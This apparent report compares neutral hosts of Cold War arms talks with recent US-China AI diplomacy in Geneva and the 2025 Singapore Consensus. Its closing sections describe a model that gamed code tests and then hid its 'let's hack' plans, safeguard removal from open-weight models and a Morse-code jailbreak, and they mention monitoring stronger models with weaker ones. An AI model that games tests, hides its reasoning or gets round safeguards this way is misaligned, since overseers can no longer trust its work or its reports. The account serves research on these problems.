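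Finland also had a treaty with the Soviet Union that obliged it to resist any attack on that country through Finnish territory. Its foreign minister, Ahti Karjalainen, was careful not to press for the role of host. He told Rogers that Finland would be pleased to host the talks if both powers wanted it, according to the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Finland* (1969).

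Austria was keener to host. Its foreign minister, Kurt Waldheim, told Rogers that Soviet agreement to Vienna mattered because it would help the city's standing as an international meeting place (State Department, *Telegram From Secretary of State Rogers to the Department of State*, 1969). He suspected that Moscow felt it owed the Finns a favour for offering to host a European security conference.

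In October Dobrynin suggested starting in Helsinki and moving to Vienna. The talks opened in Helsinki on 17 November 1969. Around New Year, the American national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, told Dobrynin by telephone that President Nixon preferred Vienna, and Dobrynin said that Moscow's position had not changed. But the next round opened in Vienna in April 1970, and the talks alternated between the two cities until 1972.

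Finland and Austria provided good offices for the SALT talks but had little to do with their content. Because the talks alternated between the two countries, neither delegation always had to work in the city it trusted less. At their first meeting, Smith and his Soviet counterpart, Vladimir Semenov, agreed between themselves to keep the sessions secret and hold no press briefings, according to Tal in *SALT Begins*. Kissinger made a secret trip to Moscow in April 1972, and Nixon signed the agreements there the following month.

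### The group that drafted compromises for East and West

Neutral states did far more in the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE). Nine states outside both alliances worked there as a group: Austria, Finland, Sweden, Switzerland, Yugoslavia, Malta, Cyprus, Liechtenstein and San Marino. The CSCE's 35 members signed the Helsinki Final Act in August 1975. It contained commitments on security, trade and human rights, which the members later met in Belgrade and Madrid to review. A concluding document could be adopted only if every member agreed.

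Gilde (2011), in *Keine neutralen Vermittler* ("Not neutral mediators"), used Austrian and Finnish archives to reconstruct what the neutral group did in Belgrade. At a preparatory meeting on the agenda in June 1977, the United States and Britain wanted one item for reviewing whether states had kept their promises and another for new proposals. The Soviet Union wanted a single item, copied from the Final Act, to keep the debate as loose as possible. The neutral group kept the Soviet wording but used dashes to split it into two paragraphs, and the Soviet delegation rejected the dashes.

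Swiss and Austrian suggestions got the talks moving again on 30 June, and over the next few weeks the group worked out nearly all the main compromises. It lost the initiative in the last ten days, when Spain and direct deals between the blocs settled the remaining issues.

The neutral states also drew up the work programmes for the main meeting, which began that autumn. This was delicate because the programmes set how much time each subject got. In December, when the blocs disagreed about how to organise the drafting of a final document, delegates asked Austria to write a compromise. They agreed on its four sentences during a coffee break on the 19th.

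The group had less success with the final document. On 1 February 1978 it circulated a 16-page draft. Washington insisted on a separate mention of human rights, and Moscow would not accept even a list of the Final Act's ten principles, because human rights were among them. The Soviet delegation's head, Yuli Vorontsov, accused the group of siding with the West. Later that month the group tried a much shorter text. Vorontsov said he could accept 95% of it. His American counterpart, Arthur Goldberg, said he could accept 99.5% but wanted a statement that the meeting had discussed human rights.

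Yugoslavia, the host, was desperate to avoid having its capital associated with a failed conference. On 27 February it presented an amendment as the neutral group's joint paper without having discussed it with the others. A host that wants a signed text for its own prestige is prone to acting alone in this way. Rudolf Bindschedler, the head of the Swiss delegation, told the group that its draft was dead. Denmark then submitted a text that the blocs had already agreed informally, and the conference adopted a short final document on 8 March. The document's main political statements still drew on a draft that the neutral group had written in December.

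Historians disagree about why the 16-page draft failed. Thomas Fischer argued that it was too Western. Gilde blames Soviet inflexibility and divisions within NATO, whose members could not agree in time on a demanding text of their own that would have made the neutral draft look more like a compromise. Gilde also points out that the same Western-leaning states mediated successfully at other CSCE meetings, which is hard to explain if their leanings were the problem.

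At the Madrid CSCE meeting, the group submitted a compromise in December 1981, days after Poland's communist government imposed martial law, and the West would not settle. In an April 1983 letter to Margaret Thatcher, members of the group defended a later version but admitted that it could not satisfy everyone (Margaret Thatcher Foundation archive, 1983). The US Helsinki Commission's *Madrid CSCE Review Meeting* (1983) reports that agreement on a final document took more than two years of negotiation. Spain, the host, joined NATO in 1982, during the meeting, but the negotiations still produced an agreement.

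### Sweden and the seismologists

After a meeting of seismologists at the Geneva disarmament conference in July 1973, two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded that occasional meetings would achieve nothing. They wanted a permanent group with a mandate from governments, unlike the unofficial Pugwash conferences of scientists. Sweden submitted papers on the idea in March 1976, and in July the disarmament conference set up the Group of Scientific Experts. Ulf Ericsson of Sweden chaired the group until his death in 1982, when Dahlman succeeded him. The group's scientific secretary, Frode Ringdal, came from Norway, a NATO member.

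The group's task was to design an international monitoring network, and it left diplomats to decide whether to ban tests. Console describes a design with two levels of data. Each station would routinely send a few measurements of every event, such as the wave's arrival time and strength, and would send full recordings only when another country requested them for events of particular interest. In trials in 1984 and 1991, data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia, analysed the results. Most of the data came from natural earthquakes, so governments could test the system without revealing anything about their weapons.

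In late 1983 the Soviet Union walked out of talks on medium-range missiles in Geneva, but the seismologists met there as usual the following February and March. They adopted their third report unanimously, as Dahlman told the Conference on Disarmament (1984) when he submitted it. Their work did not bring a test ban any closer while the governments opposed one. But when negotiators wrote the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, scientists from both camps had already designed a seismic network and were testing it at full scale. By contrast, the 1958 experts had no standing group to revise their findings when new data arrived.

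### How neutral the neutrals were

The table below separates what third countries did in each case from what the rivals did for themselves.

| Case | Place | Procedure | Proposals | Technical work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference of Experts, 1958 | Switzerland | The two camps | The two camps | Scientists from the two camps |
| Eight-nation memorandum, 1962 | Switzerland | United States and Soviet Union, as co-chairs | The eight non-aligned members | Left to a future scientific commission |
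| SALT, 1969–72 | Finland and Austria | The two delegations | The two delegations | The two governments |
| CSCE in Belgrade, 1977–78 | Yugoslavia | Work programmes by the neutral states | Neutral group, then the blocs | None |
| Group of Scientific Experts, 1976–96 | Switzerland | Swedish chairmen | Sweden proposed the group | Scientists from both camps and from neutral states |

Several of these third countries had ties to the West that did not fit their declared policies. In 1951 the United States imposed an embargo on strategic exports to the Eastern bloc and threatened Switzerland with economic sanctions. The Swiss accepted the Hotz-Linder agreement, an informal understanding to cut trade in strategic goods with communist states. The historian Sacha Zala told Swissinfo (2024) that they avoided a formal treaty to remain officially neutral.

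According to the CIA's *Switzerland*, a declassified assessment of Swiss export laws, Switzerland kept some distance by refusing to consult American officials about particularly sensitive exports. It thought consulting them would amount to joining COCOM, the committee through which Western states coordinated the embargo. Sweden assured Washington in 1951 that it would not let strategic goods pass through to other countries, according to an Office of the Historian document.

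Sweden's military ties went further. In 1994 a Swedish government commission concluded that the country had secretly prepared from 1949 to 1969 to receive Western military help if the Soviet Union attacked. Moscow probably knew part of this. In 1952 a Soviet fighter shot down a Swedish aircraft that was gathering signals intelligence over the Baltic, and Stig Wennerström, a Swedish air force colonel, spied for the Soviet Union until his arrest in 1963.

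In 1970, the CIA and West Germany's intelligence service secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to governments, and rigged the machines so that they could read customers' messages. The customers included India, one of the eight countries that wrote the 1962 memorandum, according to TRT World's *Parliament says Switzerland benefitted from CIA-controlled encryption firm* (2020). A Swiss parliamentary committee found that the country's foreign intelligence service had known who owned the company since 1993, had used that knowledge to decrypt foreign messages, and had not told the responsible minister. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020) gives an English account of the findings. On this evidence, the CIA exploited Switzerland's reputation during the Cold War, but the committee did not establish that the Swiss government was then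 a partner in the operation.

### Why both camps kept using them

Secrecy explains Crypto AG's success, because no government would knowingly have bought a rigged machine, but it explains much less about the choice of hosts. The Soviet Union was not one of the company's customers. The affair became public only in 2020, so nobody can know whether Moscow would have stopped going to Geneva if it had found out in 1975. Even in 2020, the states that had been spied on stayed quiet. Swissinfo suggests that by commenting they would have admitted their own negligence.

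Other leanings were public. Austria, Sweden and Switzerland were openly market democracies, and every American negotiator knew how close Finland was to the Soviet Union. These leanings hardly mattered when the host only had to provide a place. Smith complained in his memoirs that Helsinki was unfit for winter negotiation, close to Leningrad and home to many Soviet agents, but he did not complain that the Finns would influence the terms. Switzerland's export policy gave it no influence over the 1958 report either, because the two camps wrote the report themselves.

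A third country's leanings mattered more when it proposed texts, as Vorontsov's anger in February 1978 shows. Yet the Soviet Union kept working with the same group in Madrid and later in Vienna. Gilde's explanation is that East and West both found it easier to accept a suggestion from a third party than the same suggestion from their opponent. The CSCE's rules must have helped too, since any member could block a document. A slanted draft could therefore embarrass Moscow but not bind it.

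Tacitly aligned states could therefore still host talks, and even draft text, as long as both rivals could refuse. Kydd's argument implies that a third party's sympathies matter most when it gives private warnings, but none of these cases depended on such a warning, so they are weaker evidence on that point. They also leave out any country that Washington or Moscow found too biased to consider, so they probably make the rivals look more tolerant than they were.

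### Differences between nuclear weapons and AI

The American and Soviet governments owned nearly all the world's nuclear weapons and employed or paid the people who designed them. If the two leaders agreed to stop testing, both countries stopped. By contrast, private companies build many of the most advanced AI systems, and they have their own customers, investors and secrets. A host that brings only officials together may leave out the people who know most about the systems.

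Nuclear explosions send seismic waves through the whole planet, so Swedish seismologists could study Soviet tests from Sweden without Moscow's cooperation. This gave a small neutral country expertise to offer. Training an AI model leaves no comparable signal, so scientists from a third country would need the cooperation of the developer or its government to examine an unreleased model.

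## Official talks on neutral ground in Geneva

On 14 May 2024, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their governments' first formal talks on AI. Switzerland played a small part, much as it had in 1958, when scientists from the Western and Soviet blocs met in the city to design a way to police a nuclear test ban. Unlike the 1958 meeting, which produced a report that both sides could negotiate from, the 2024 talks ended with a separate statement from each government, and the two sides never held a second round.

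### From Woodside to Geneva

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, near San Francisco, in November 2023, and both said that government experts should discuss the risks of advanced AI. In January 2024 Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, met the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, in Bangkok, and they planned the talks for the spring. In late April the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, said in Beijing that the talks were a few weeks away. They were held in Geneva six months after the Woodside meeting and lasted one day.

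Before the talks, the White House said their purpose was for the United States and China to exchange views on how each understood and addressed the risks of advanced AI systems. RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary from a Singaporean school of international studies, described the delegates as mid-level officials and noted that neither country expected a tangible result.

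Neither government explained in its account of the meeting why they chose Geneva, but some reasons are easy to guess. Both countries keep permanent missions to the United Nations there, with their own diplomats, secure rooms and communications, so neither delegation had to rely much on its host. It was also an American election year, and a Chinese delegation coming to Washington to discuss AI would have drawn more criticism than one going to Geneva.

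Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center led the American side. Chhabra handled technology at the National Security Council (the president's foreign policy staff), and Center was the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. Yang Tao, who led the Chinese side, headed the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania and handled relations with the United States rather than technology. His delegation also included officials from the ministries of science and of industry, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

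### Two accounts of one meeting

The session was closed to the press. The National Security Council described the talks a day later, and Beijing gave its own version, according to the Associated Press article *In first AI dialogue, US cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* by Keaten and Chan. Each government wrote its statement, or readout, for its own audience. The table compares the two point by point, using the White House text and the Chinese text that the newsletter Geopolitechs reproduced from a foreign ministry WeChat account.

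| Point | American readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Name for the event | Talks on AI risk and safety | The first meeting of an intergovernmental dialogue on AI |
| Tone | Candid and constructive | In-depth, professional and constructive |
| Subjects | Each side's approach to AI safety and risk management | Risks of the technology, global governance and other issues |
| What AI should be | Safe, secure and trustworthy, with benefits for developing and developed countries | People-centred, beneficial, safe and fair |
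| Who should set rules | A global consensus, with no institution named | The United Nations in the leading role |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | American "restrictions and pressure" on AI |
| Common ground | None stated, beyond the exchange of views | AI brings opportunities and risks, and both sides will carry out what the presidents agreed |
| What comes next | Washington wants open lines of communication | No date for another meeting |

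Each side's readout includes its own complaint and omits the other's. The American text includes Washington's accusation that Beijing had misused AI, without specifying the misuse, but leaves out Beijing's complaint about export controls, which appears only in the Chinese text.

The Chinese name for the event implies that more meetings would follow, whereas the American text mentions only the need to keep talking. The Chinese text also lists other issues of "mutual concern", in Geopolitechs's translation, though the original is closer to "issues that each side is concerned about". That wording leaves room for export controls, which Beijing wanted to discuss and Washington did not.

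The talks produced no joint text, no working group, no shared method for testing models and no way to warn the other side about a dangerous incident. RSIS suggested that later rounds take up human control over nuclear weapons, a commitment that a State Department official had urged China to match earlier that month. The two presidents agreed on that principle in November 2024 at a separate summit in Lima. The Oxford report *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* lists the nuclear agreement and the Geneva round as separate steps.

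### Why the dialogue lapsed

In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, blames a mismatch between the delegations. He writes that the Americans brought technical experts to talk about the most extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. Under a "chips for safety" deal, the United States would have eased its controls on advanced chips in return for Chinese safety commitments. Washington rejected this idea in 2024, and Singer thinks it was right to.

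The readouts support part of this. A diplomat chaired the Chinese side, and its public complaint was about restrictions. But the Chinese delegation also included people from bodies that regulate or fund AI, and Center, on the American side, worked for the State Department. The published lists name agencies and only a few individuals, so they don't show who in the room could have discussed how to test a model.

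Domestic politics is another possible explanation for the lack of a second round. A week after the talks, RSIS warned that a Trump administration might suspend them, and Trump took office in January 2025. A year later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for a revival of the official dialogue, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China, which implies that the dialogue had stopped. But the change of president cannot explain why no second round took place in the eight months Biden remained in office after Geneva. The dispute over the agenda is probably a better explanation for that gap.

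The way both governments divide responsibility for AI cannot have helped. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* counts nine American bodies with something to contribute on advanced AI, none of them clearly responsible for testing models or for diplomacy with rivals about risk. It finds a similar problem in Beijing. So even when two presidents have endorsed a meeting, it may be no official's job to arrange the next one.

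None of these explanations has anything to do with Geneva. Switzerland could not have offered Beijing chips or chosen which agency the White House put in charge. The two governments took up AI again in 2026, mainly through summits in each other's countries.

### The company meetings of 2023

Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere had already met Chinese experts in Geneva for less formal talks in July and October 2023, the Financial Times reported in January 2024. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*, which relays that report, the companies sent scientists and policy specialists, and the Chinese participants came from Tsinghua University and other state institutions. They discussed AI's risks and ways to encourage investment in safety research. One participant said the organisers had briefed American, British and Chinese officials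 beforehand.

The organiser was the Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation that mostly works on the Middle East. Its founder, Salman Shaikh, confirmed its role on the record. The Virginia Star's *U.S. Firms Worked Covertly with Chinese Experts to Brainstorm AI Policy* (2024) reprints his explanation that the group had seen a chance to bring together "key US and Chinese actors working on AI". The dates, city and guest list come from unnamed sources in one Financial Times report, which every later article repeats. When the newspaper asked the Chinese embassy in London about the meetings, the embassy expressed general support for discussing AI governance.

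ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu, all large Chinese AI developers, did not take part in the meetings, according to Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'*. Their absence limited what the meetings could do, because American engineers who trained advanced models met Chinese academics, who could explain Beijing's thinking but couldn't change how a Chinese company tested its products. The meetings did stay out of the press for months, which is what the participants needed from the venue.

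### The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue

The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (HD) is a mediation organisation headquartered in Geneva. It has more than 300 staff, has worked in China since 2008 and is best known for its work in armed conflicts. Its AI work concerns weapons. HD ran a two-year consultation, in person and online, among Chinese and American experts and a third group from Europe and Latin America. The participants were academics and former officials with backgrounds in the military, intelligence, diplomacy, law and weapons design. HD wanted to see whether the participants could agree on limits without having to defend their governments' public positions.

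The result was a draft code of conduct for military systems that use AI. According to the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's *Code of Conduct on AI-enabled military systems*, the experts agreed only that considering restrictions like those in the code could make the systems safer and accidents less likely. That falls well short of recommending that their governments adopt it.

HD then worked with Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy on four meetings between Chinese and European experts in 2024 and 2025. The center's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how the experts moved from listing risks to working through scenarios. In one scenario, software that advises naval commanders mistakes a civilian ship for a military one, and the countries involved have no agreed procedure for contacting each other. The experts recommended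 inviting officials from defence and foreign ministries to future meetings as observers, so that the conclusions might influence policy.

Americans did not take part in that series. Tsinghua's centre talks to them through a separate Track 2 dialogue with the Brookings Institution in Washington. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), participants said that mutual interest, not mutual trust, had kept the dialogue going. Geneva competes with other places to host such meetings. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) reported that American and Chinese experts with close government ties were meeting in Thailand in the week of the official talks in May 2024, and called their exchange deeper than the official one.

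### What Switzerland provides

The Swiss government's contribution is mostly practical. It can admit delegates whom the rivals might be slow to admit themselves. Because most governments have missions to the United Nations in Geneva, a delegation can add talks on AI to a trip that its ministry would approve anyway, and its presence in the city reveals little about why it came. Mediators such as HD can register under Swiss law and keep permanent staff near the diplomats they need.

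The Swiss federal government pays to keep this arrangement going. In July 2025 a Swiss official said the government had approved CHF 269 million to strengthen Geneva's role in international cooperation, according to Digital Watch's *Welcome address* (2025). That money supports all of Geneva's international work, of which AI meetings are a small part.

The Federal Council, Switzerland's government, also claims a political advantage. Its *Neutrality Initiative*, an official summary of a referendum question, gives neutrality as one reason the country can provide good offices. This is plausible for wars, but it is less obvious why a promise to stay out of wars should reassure two countries competing over chips. A fact sheet from the foreign ministry (FDFA), *Droit de la neutralité, politique de neutralité et pratique de la neutralité* (2026), explains that the international law of neutrality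 applies only to armed conflicts between states, and only when they reach a certain length and intensity. On technology, Switzerland's impartiality is a policy that the government can change.

### Sanctions, tariffs and chips

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Switzerland adopted most of the European Union's sanctions. Moscow said this breached Swiss neutrality. Swiss opponents of the sanctions collected signatures for a constitutional amendment that would have banned the country from cooperating with military alliances unless it faced attack. The amendment would also have barred sanctions on warring states unless the United Nations had imposed them, and required the government to use the country's neutrality to mediate.

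Swiss voters rejected the neutrality amendment on 27 September 2026. Le News' *Swiss voters decisively reject initiatives on neutrality and food security* (2026) reports that 70.1% voted against it and that it lost in every canton. The Straits Times' *Swiss voters reject bid to enshrine stricter neutrality by big margin* reports that Russia had urged the Swiss to vote for it. It also quotes Fabio Wasserfallen, a Bern political scientist, who said that voters like neutrality and approve of how the government applies it. After the vote, the foreign minister, Ignazio Cassis, said Switzerland would remain neutral and continue to decide on sanctions case by case, according to *Swiss voters reject initiative to tighten constitutional neutrality* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. Xinhua's report did not criticise the result.

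Switzerland has also moved closer to Western defence organisations. In March 2026 it signed a foreign and security policy declaration with the European Union that makes it easier for Swiss personnel to join EU peacekeeping missions. Cassis said the declaration created no obligations, according to Report's *Switzerland to participate in EU peacekeeping missions* (2026). In July the country joined a NATO partnership for buying ammunition, according to the headline of Swissinfo's *Switzerland joins NATO ammunition purchasing pact* (2026).

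These steps have damaged Switzerland's standing in Moscow more than in Beijing because they concern Russia's war. For Chinese officials, the more direct question is whether Switzerland would copy Western measures against China. The case-by-case policy that voters upheld doesn't rule that out.

The United States has meanwhile not treated Switzerland as a close ally. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that let 18 partners buy advanced AI chips almost freely and limited sales to most other countries, including Switzerland. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, before the main limits applied. In August 2025 the United States put a 39% tariff on Swiss goods, and in November the two governments agreed to cut it to 15%.

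This treatment might make Beijing less likely to see Switzerland as an American proxy. It also gives Washington a way to apply pressure, because the Swiss government depends on American customers and chips and so has reasons to avoid annoying the White House. The pressure would matter most if Swiss officials had to choose which Chinese scientists to invite or judge whose draft was fairer.

The law of neutrality would not stop Switzerland from joining Pax Silica or WAICO, because both deal with technology and neither is a military alliance. Staying out of both would keep Switzerland equally distant from the two camps, though research on mediators in civil wars suggests that ties to both sides can work better than ties to neither. The Federal Council did not mention either organisation when it set out its plans for the AI summit it will hold in Geneva in 2027.

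### The United Nations dialogue of July 2026

Geneva hosted the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance on 6 and 7 July 2026. The UN General Assembly had created the dialogue in August 2025 and chosen Geneva for its first session and New York for the next.

The dialogue was closer to Beijing's preferences than to Washington's. In its May 2024 readout, China had called for the United Nations to lead on AI rules, while the United States had referred to consensus in its own readout without naming an institution. The United States still took part, and the co-chairs' summary from the meeting is not binding.

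Switzerland stated its own position as host. Albert Rösti, the minister responsible for communications, told the meeting that AI governance must put people at the centre. He also called for a "multi-stakeholder" process, as reported in Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). The term usually means giving companies, researchers and campaigners a place beside states.

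A meeting of more than 160 delegations suits rivals who want to be seen taking part. It is much less useful for a frank exchange about a dangerous model, because every delegation hears what an official says there. But it brings AI officials from both camps to Geneva, where they can also meet quietly, and outsiders cannot count how often they do.

### The Geneva AI Summit of June 2027

Switzerland will host and convene the next global AI summit, the fifth in the series that began at Bletchley Park, on 21 and 22 June 2027 at Palexpo, an exhibition centre in Geneva. President Guy Parmelin announced this at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, calling Geneva "the epicentre of multilateralism", according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence*. The United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit.

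The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a press release of 12 August, names two priorities: AI as a source of prosperity and progress for everyone, and its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. The summit's motto is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The release does not mention the topics that Washington and Beijing failed to discuss properly in 2024, such as how to test models for extreme risks, though they would fit under the second priority.

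Fabiola Gianotti will coordinate the summit as the Federal Council's delegate. Her task is to help shape the programme and persuade senior people to come. From 2016 to 2025 she ran CERN, the particle physics laboratory outside Geneva, which has long brought together scientists from rival countries. That experience is relevant, although physicists who share an accelerator have fewer secrets to protect than AI companies do.

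The government estimates that the main event will cost about CHF 6 million. Blick's *Genève recevra le plus grand sommet mondial sur l'IA en 2027* reports that the government will not hold a meeting of heads of state and government, to save money, and that it will ask companies to help pay. The Federal Council has said that sponsors will have no influence over the agenda or the political results. This promise matters to rivals because the companies with the most money to give to an AI summit are largely American.

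Prime Minister Narendra Modi and President Lula of Brazil attended the New Delhi meeting, but Geneva leaves out national leaders, which changes who else is likely to come. Ministers, scientists and executives gain less standing from an event without leaders, so the organisers will have to attract them with what they can learn there. A lower-level meeting also carries less political risk at home, which could make it easier for Chinese and American officials to appear on the same programme.

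Swiss officials said in June that they had chosen the name "Geneva AI Summit" to suggest inclusiveness and neutrality, according to *Geneva selected to host the 2027 AI summit to protect fundamental rights*, from the Indian news site ThePrint. The article also reports their hope that the summit would align innovation with a "rules-based international order". Western governments use that phrase often, and Chinese diplomats have criticised it as a cover for rules that a few countries wrote. A host that wants both blocs to attend would do better to leave it out of the invitations.

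The summit is open to governments, international organisations, universities, companies and civil society. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) also describes a series of preparatory events, called Road to Geneva, for discussion and consultation in the months beforehand. Neither announcement names the countries Switzerland will invite or specifies the rank of the delegates it hopes they will send.

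## How scientists from rival countries agreed a text in Singapore

Scientists and company staff from the United States and China worked on one document in Singapore less than a year after the Geneva talks ended in two separate statements. They met on 26 April 2025, and Singapore published the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* 12 days later. It lists research problems and has 113 names at the front, including people who worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

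### A safety meeting beside a machine-learning conference

Singapore's digital agency, IMDA, organised the second Singapore Conference on AI with support from the digital ministry, according to the conference's *SCAI 2025*. The first conference, in December 2023, had produced 12 broad questions about AI's future. The second was meant to produce agreement on which safety research mattered most.

Many of the more than 100 participants probably had another reason to be in Singapore, because the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large academic meeting on machine learning, brought some 8,500 people to the city at the same time. In *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI*, Teo (2025) said she believed ICLR had never met in Asia before, so it made sense to organise a Singapore AI Research Week as well. Smart Nation Singapore's *Singapore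 AI Research Week 2025* shows that the safety meeting was held on the Saturday.

Holding the meeting in the same week as ICLR made it cheaper and politically easier to attend. A university or company that had approved a trip to ICLR had to approve only one more day. Chinese and American researchers routinely attend ICLR together, so nobody had to explain to critics at home why they had travelled overseas to meet the other side.

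In February 2025 the United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, and the next summit, in India, was a year away. Davies (2025) reported in *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash* that Singapore's government held its own meeting rather than wait. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who helped plan the meeting, told her that Paris had "left a misimpression that people don’t agree about AI safety". Teo said in her speech that Singapore had already worked with the United States to align approaches to AI governance and had discussed AI safety in a policy dialogue with China the year before.

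Eight scientists planned the programme. Tegmark, Dawn Song and Stuart Russell worked in the United States, Xue Lan and Ya-Qin Zhang at Tsinghua, Yoshua Bengio and Tegan Maharaj at the Montreal institute Mila, and Luke Ong at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. At least six of them had taken part in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, so they knew one another and had argued over joint wording before.

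### From a draft to a joint text

The committee began with material that others had already reviewed. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) draws research proposals from the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. Thirty-three governments backed the report at the time, so it was hard to dismiss as one country's view.

They also used 13 other lists and papers on research priorities. The institutions behind these sources were the British AI safety institute, the American standards agency NIST, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. No Chinese company or agency contributed under its own name, but Chinese scientists contributed through another source, a 2024 article in *Science* by Bengio, Song, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua and others.

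The committee turned all this into a consultation draft and sent it to every participant. The participants commented in writing and in person, and the writers revised the draft several times.

The meeting itself left little time for argument. According to the Singapore Conference on AI's *Programme for SCAI 2025* (2025), Bengio opened with a talk on the Safety Report and future research. Participants then had 90 minutes on building safe systems, an hour in smaller groups, 90 minutes on assessing risk and an hour on control. Divided equally among more than 100 people, those five hours would have given each less than three minutes to speak. Most of the agreement must have come from the draft and the written comments, which gave the people who wrote the draft considerable influence.

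Five people coordinated the writing. Wan Sie Lee and Vanessa Wilfred worked for IMDA, and Tegmark, Sören Mindermann and Stephen Casper worked at MIT or Mila. Singapore put its own officials on the writing team, which went further than the good offices Switzerland had provided for the official talks. No one from a Chinese institution was on the team, although Xue and Zhang sat on the committee behind the draft.

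Researchers also use the same words to mean different things. "Alignment", for example, has many definitions in the AI literature, some of which contradict each other. The writers added a glossary, explained that it applied only to this document, and did not claim their definitions were better than others. This allowed more than 100 people to avoid arguing about what counts as artificial general intelligence.

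The document lists the participants who contributed by name and employer, but nobody signed it. A note says that they took part as individuals and that their views do not necessarily reflect those of their organisations. A listing therefore shows that someone took part and presumably did not object to being named, but not that OpenAI or Tsinghua endorsed anything. The document is still a joint text, though being listed in it commits a person to less than signing one of the IDAIS statements.

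### Who the 113 contributors worked for

The table sorts the 113 people by the country where their first-named employer has its headquarters. Google DeepMind is in London but counts as American because it belongs to Google. A few non-profits with staff in several countries could be classified differently, which would change the totals slightly.

| Type of employer | Everyone | In the United States | In China |
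|---|---|---|---|
| Universities and research institutes | 46 | 11 | 13 |
| Non-profits, think tanks and industry bodies | 27 | 19 | 2 |
| Governments and international organisations | 21 | 1 | 0 |
| Companies | 19 | 13 | 0 |
| Total | 113 | 44 | 15 |

Singapore had 21 contributors, Britain 12 and Canada 8. The remaining 13 came mostly from France, Japan, South Korea and international bodies.

Eleven of the contributors worked for big American developers: four at Google DeepMind, two each at OpenAI and Microsoft, and one each at Anthropic, Meta and xAI. Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Tencent and other Chinese companies had no contributors. Eight of the 15 contributors from Chinese institutions worked at Tsinghua. The others came from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation.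 The 2023 company meetings in Geneva had the same imbalance.

The participant list included no one from the Chinese government or the US federal government. The only American official on it worked for New York City's technology office. The British, Japanese and South Korean AI safety institutes and the European Union's AI Office sent people, but the American institute did not. The two governments' absence made the text easier to agree on, since no one had to defend either one's position, but it also meant that neither had any part in it.

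### What the three research areas contain

Song and colleagues sort the research into three areas: developing trustworthy systems, assessing risk, and controlling systems after their release.

One problem in the work on development is how to specify what a system should do. A chatbot trained to say things users approve of can learn to flatter them. Song and colleagues describe a system that found weaknesses in how its code was scored. It wrote "let's hack" in its reasoning and passed the tests without solving the problems. When the developer trained it not to make such plans, it learned to hide them.

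Another development problem concerns open-weight models, which people in any country can download and modify, wherever the model was released. A developer can train such a model to refuse dangerous requests, but someone else can often remove the safeguards with a few dozen training steps on harmful material. No one has a reliable way to prevent this.

To assess risk, researchers ask how much a model helps someone who wants to do harm. An *uplift study* compares how well people do a task with and without the model. If both groups plan an attack equally well, the model has added little. But such a study covers only what the researchers think of trying. Song and colleagues mention a model that consistently gave bomb-making instructions when users asked in Morse code, a flaw people discovered only after its release.

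Risk assessment is also difficult because outside testers need close access to a model, and its developer fears theft. Song and colleagues propose testing that is blind in both directions, so that the tester could not read the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, and the developer could not see exactly which tests were run. Engineers know roughly how to build such a system but have not settled how much access each kind of test needs. If they do, an American tester might one day examine a Chinese model, or the reverse, without either side revealing its secrets.

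For systems already in use, the hardest problem is how people or weaker AI systems can supervise a stronger one. One idea is to have two strong systems debate while a weaker judge decides which is right. Another is to have a trusted weaker system monitor an untrusted stronger one. Song and colleagues warn that such methods might fail against systems far more capable than humans.

The control research also covers devices built into AI chips that could record who is running what, where, and on how many chips, or block unauthorised jobs. Governments might use these devices to check whether others were keeping an international agreement, although engineers still have to build and install them.

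The same part of the document goes further and calls for "gathering intelligence" on the distribution of AI hardware, "both legal and illegal". This is surprising in a text that lists eight people from Tsinghua, given Beijing's anger over American chip controls. The passage does not mention export controls or smuggling, and its stated purposes are to assess the risk of misuse and direct resources to beneficial uses. Chinese participants may have accepted it because it was general, or because it was one paragraph in a long technical document.

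### Why rivals would share this research

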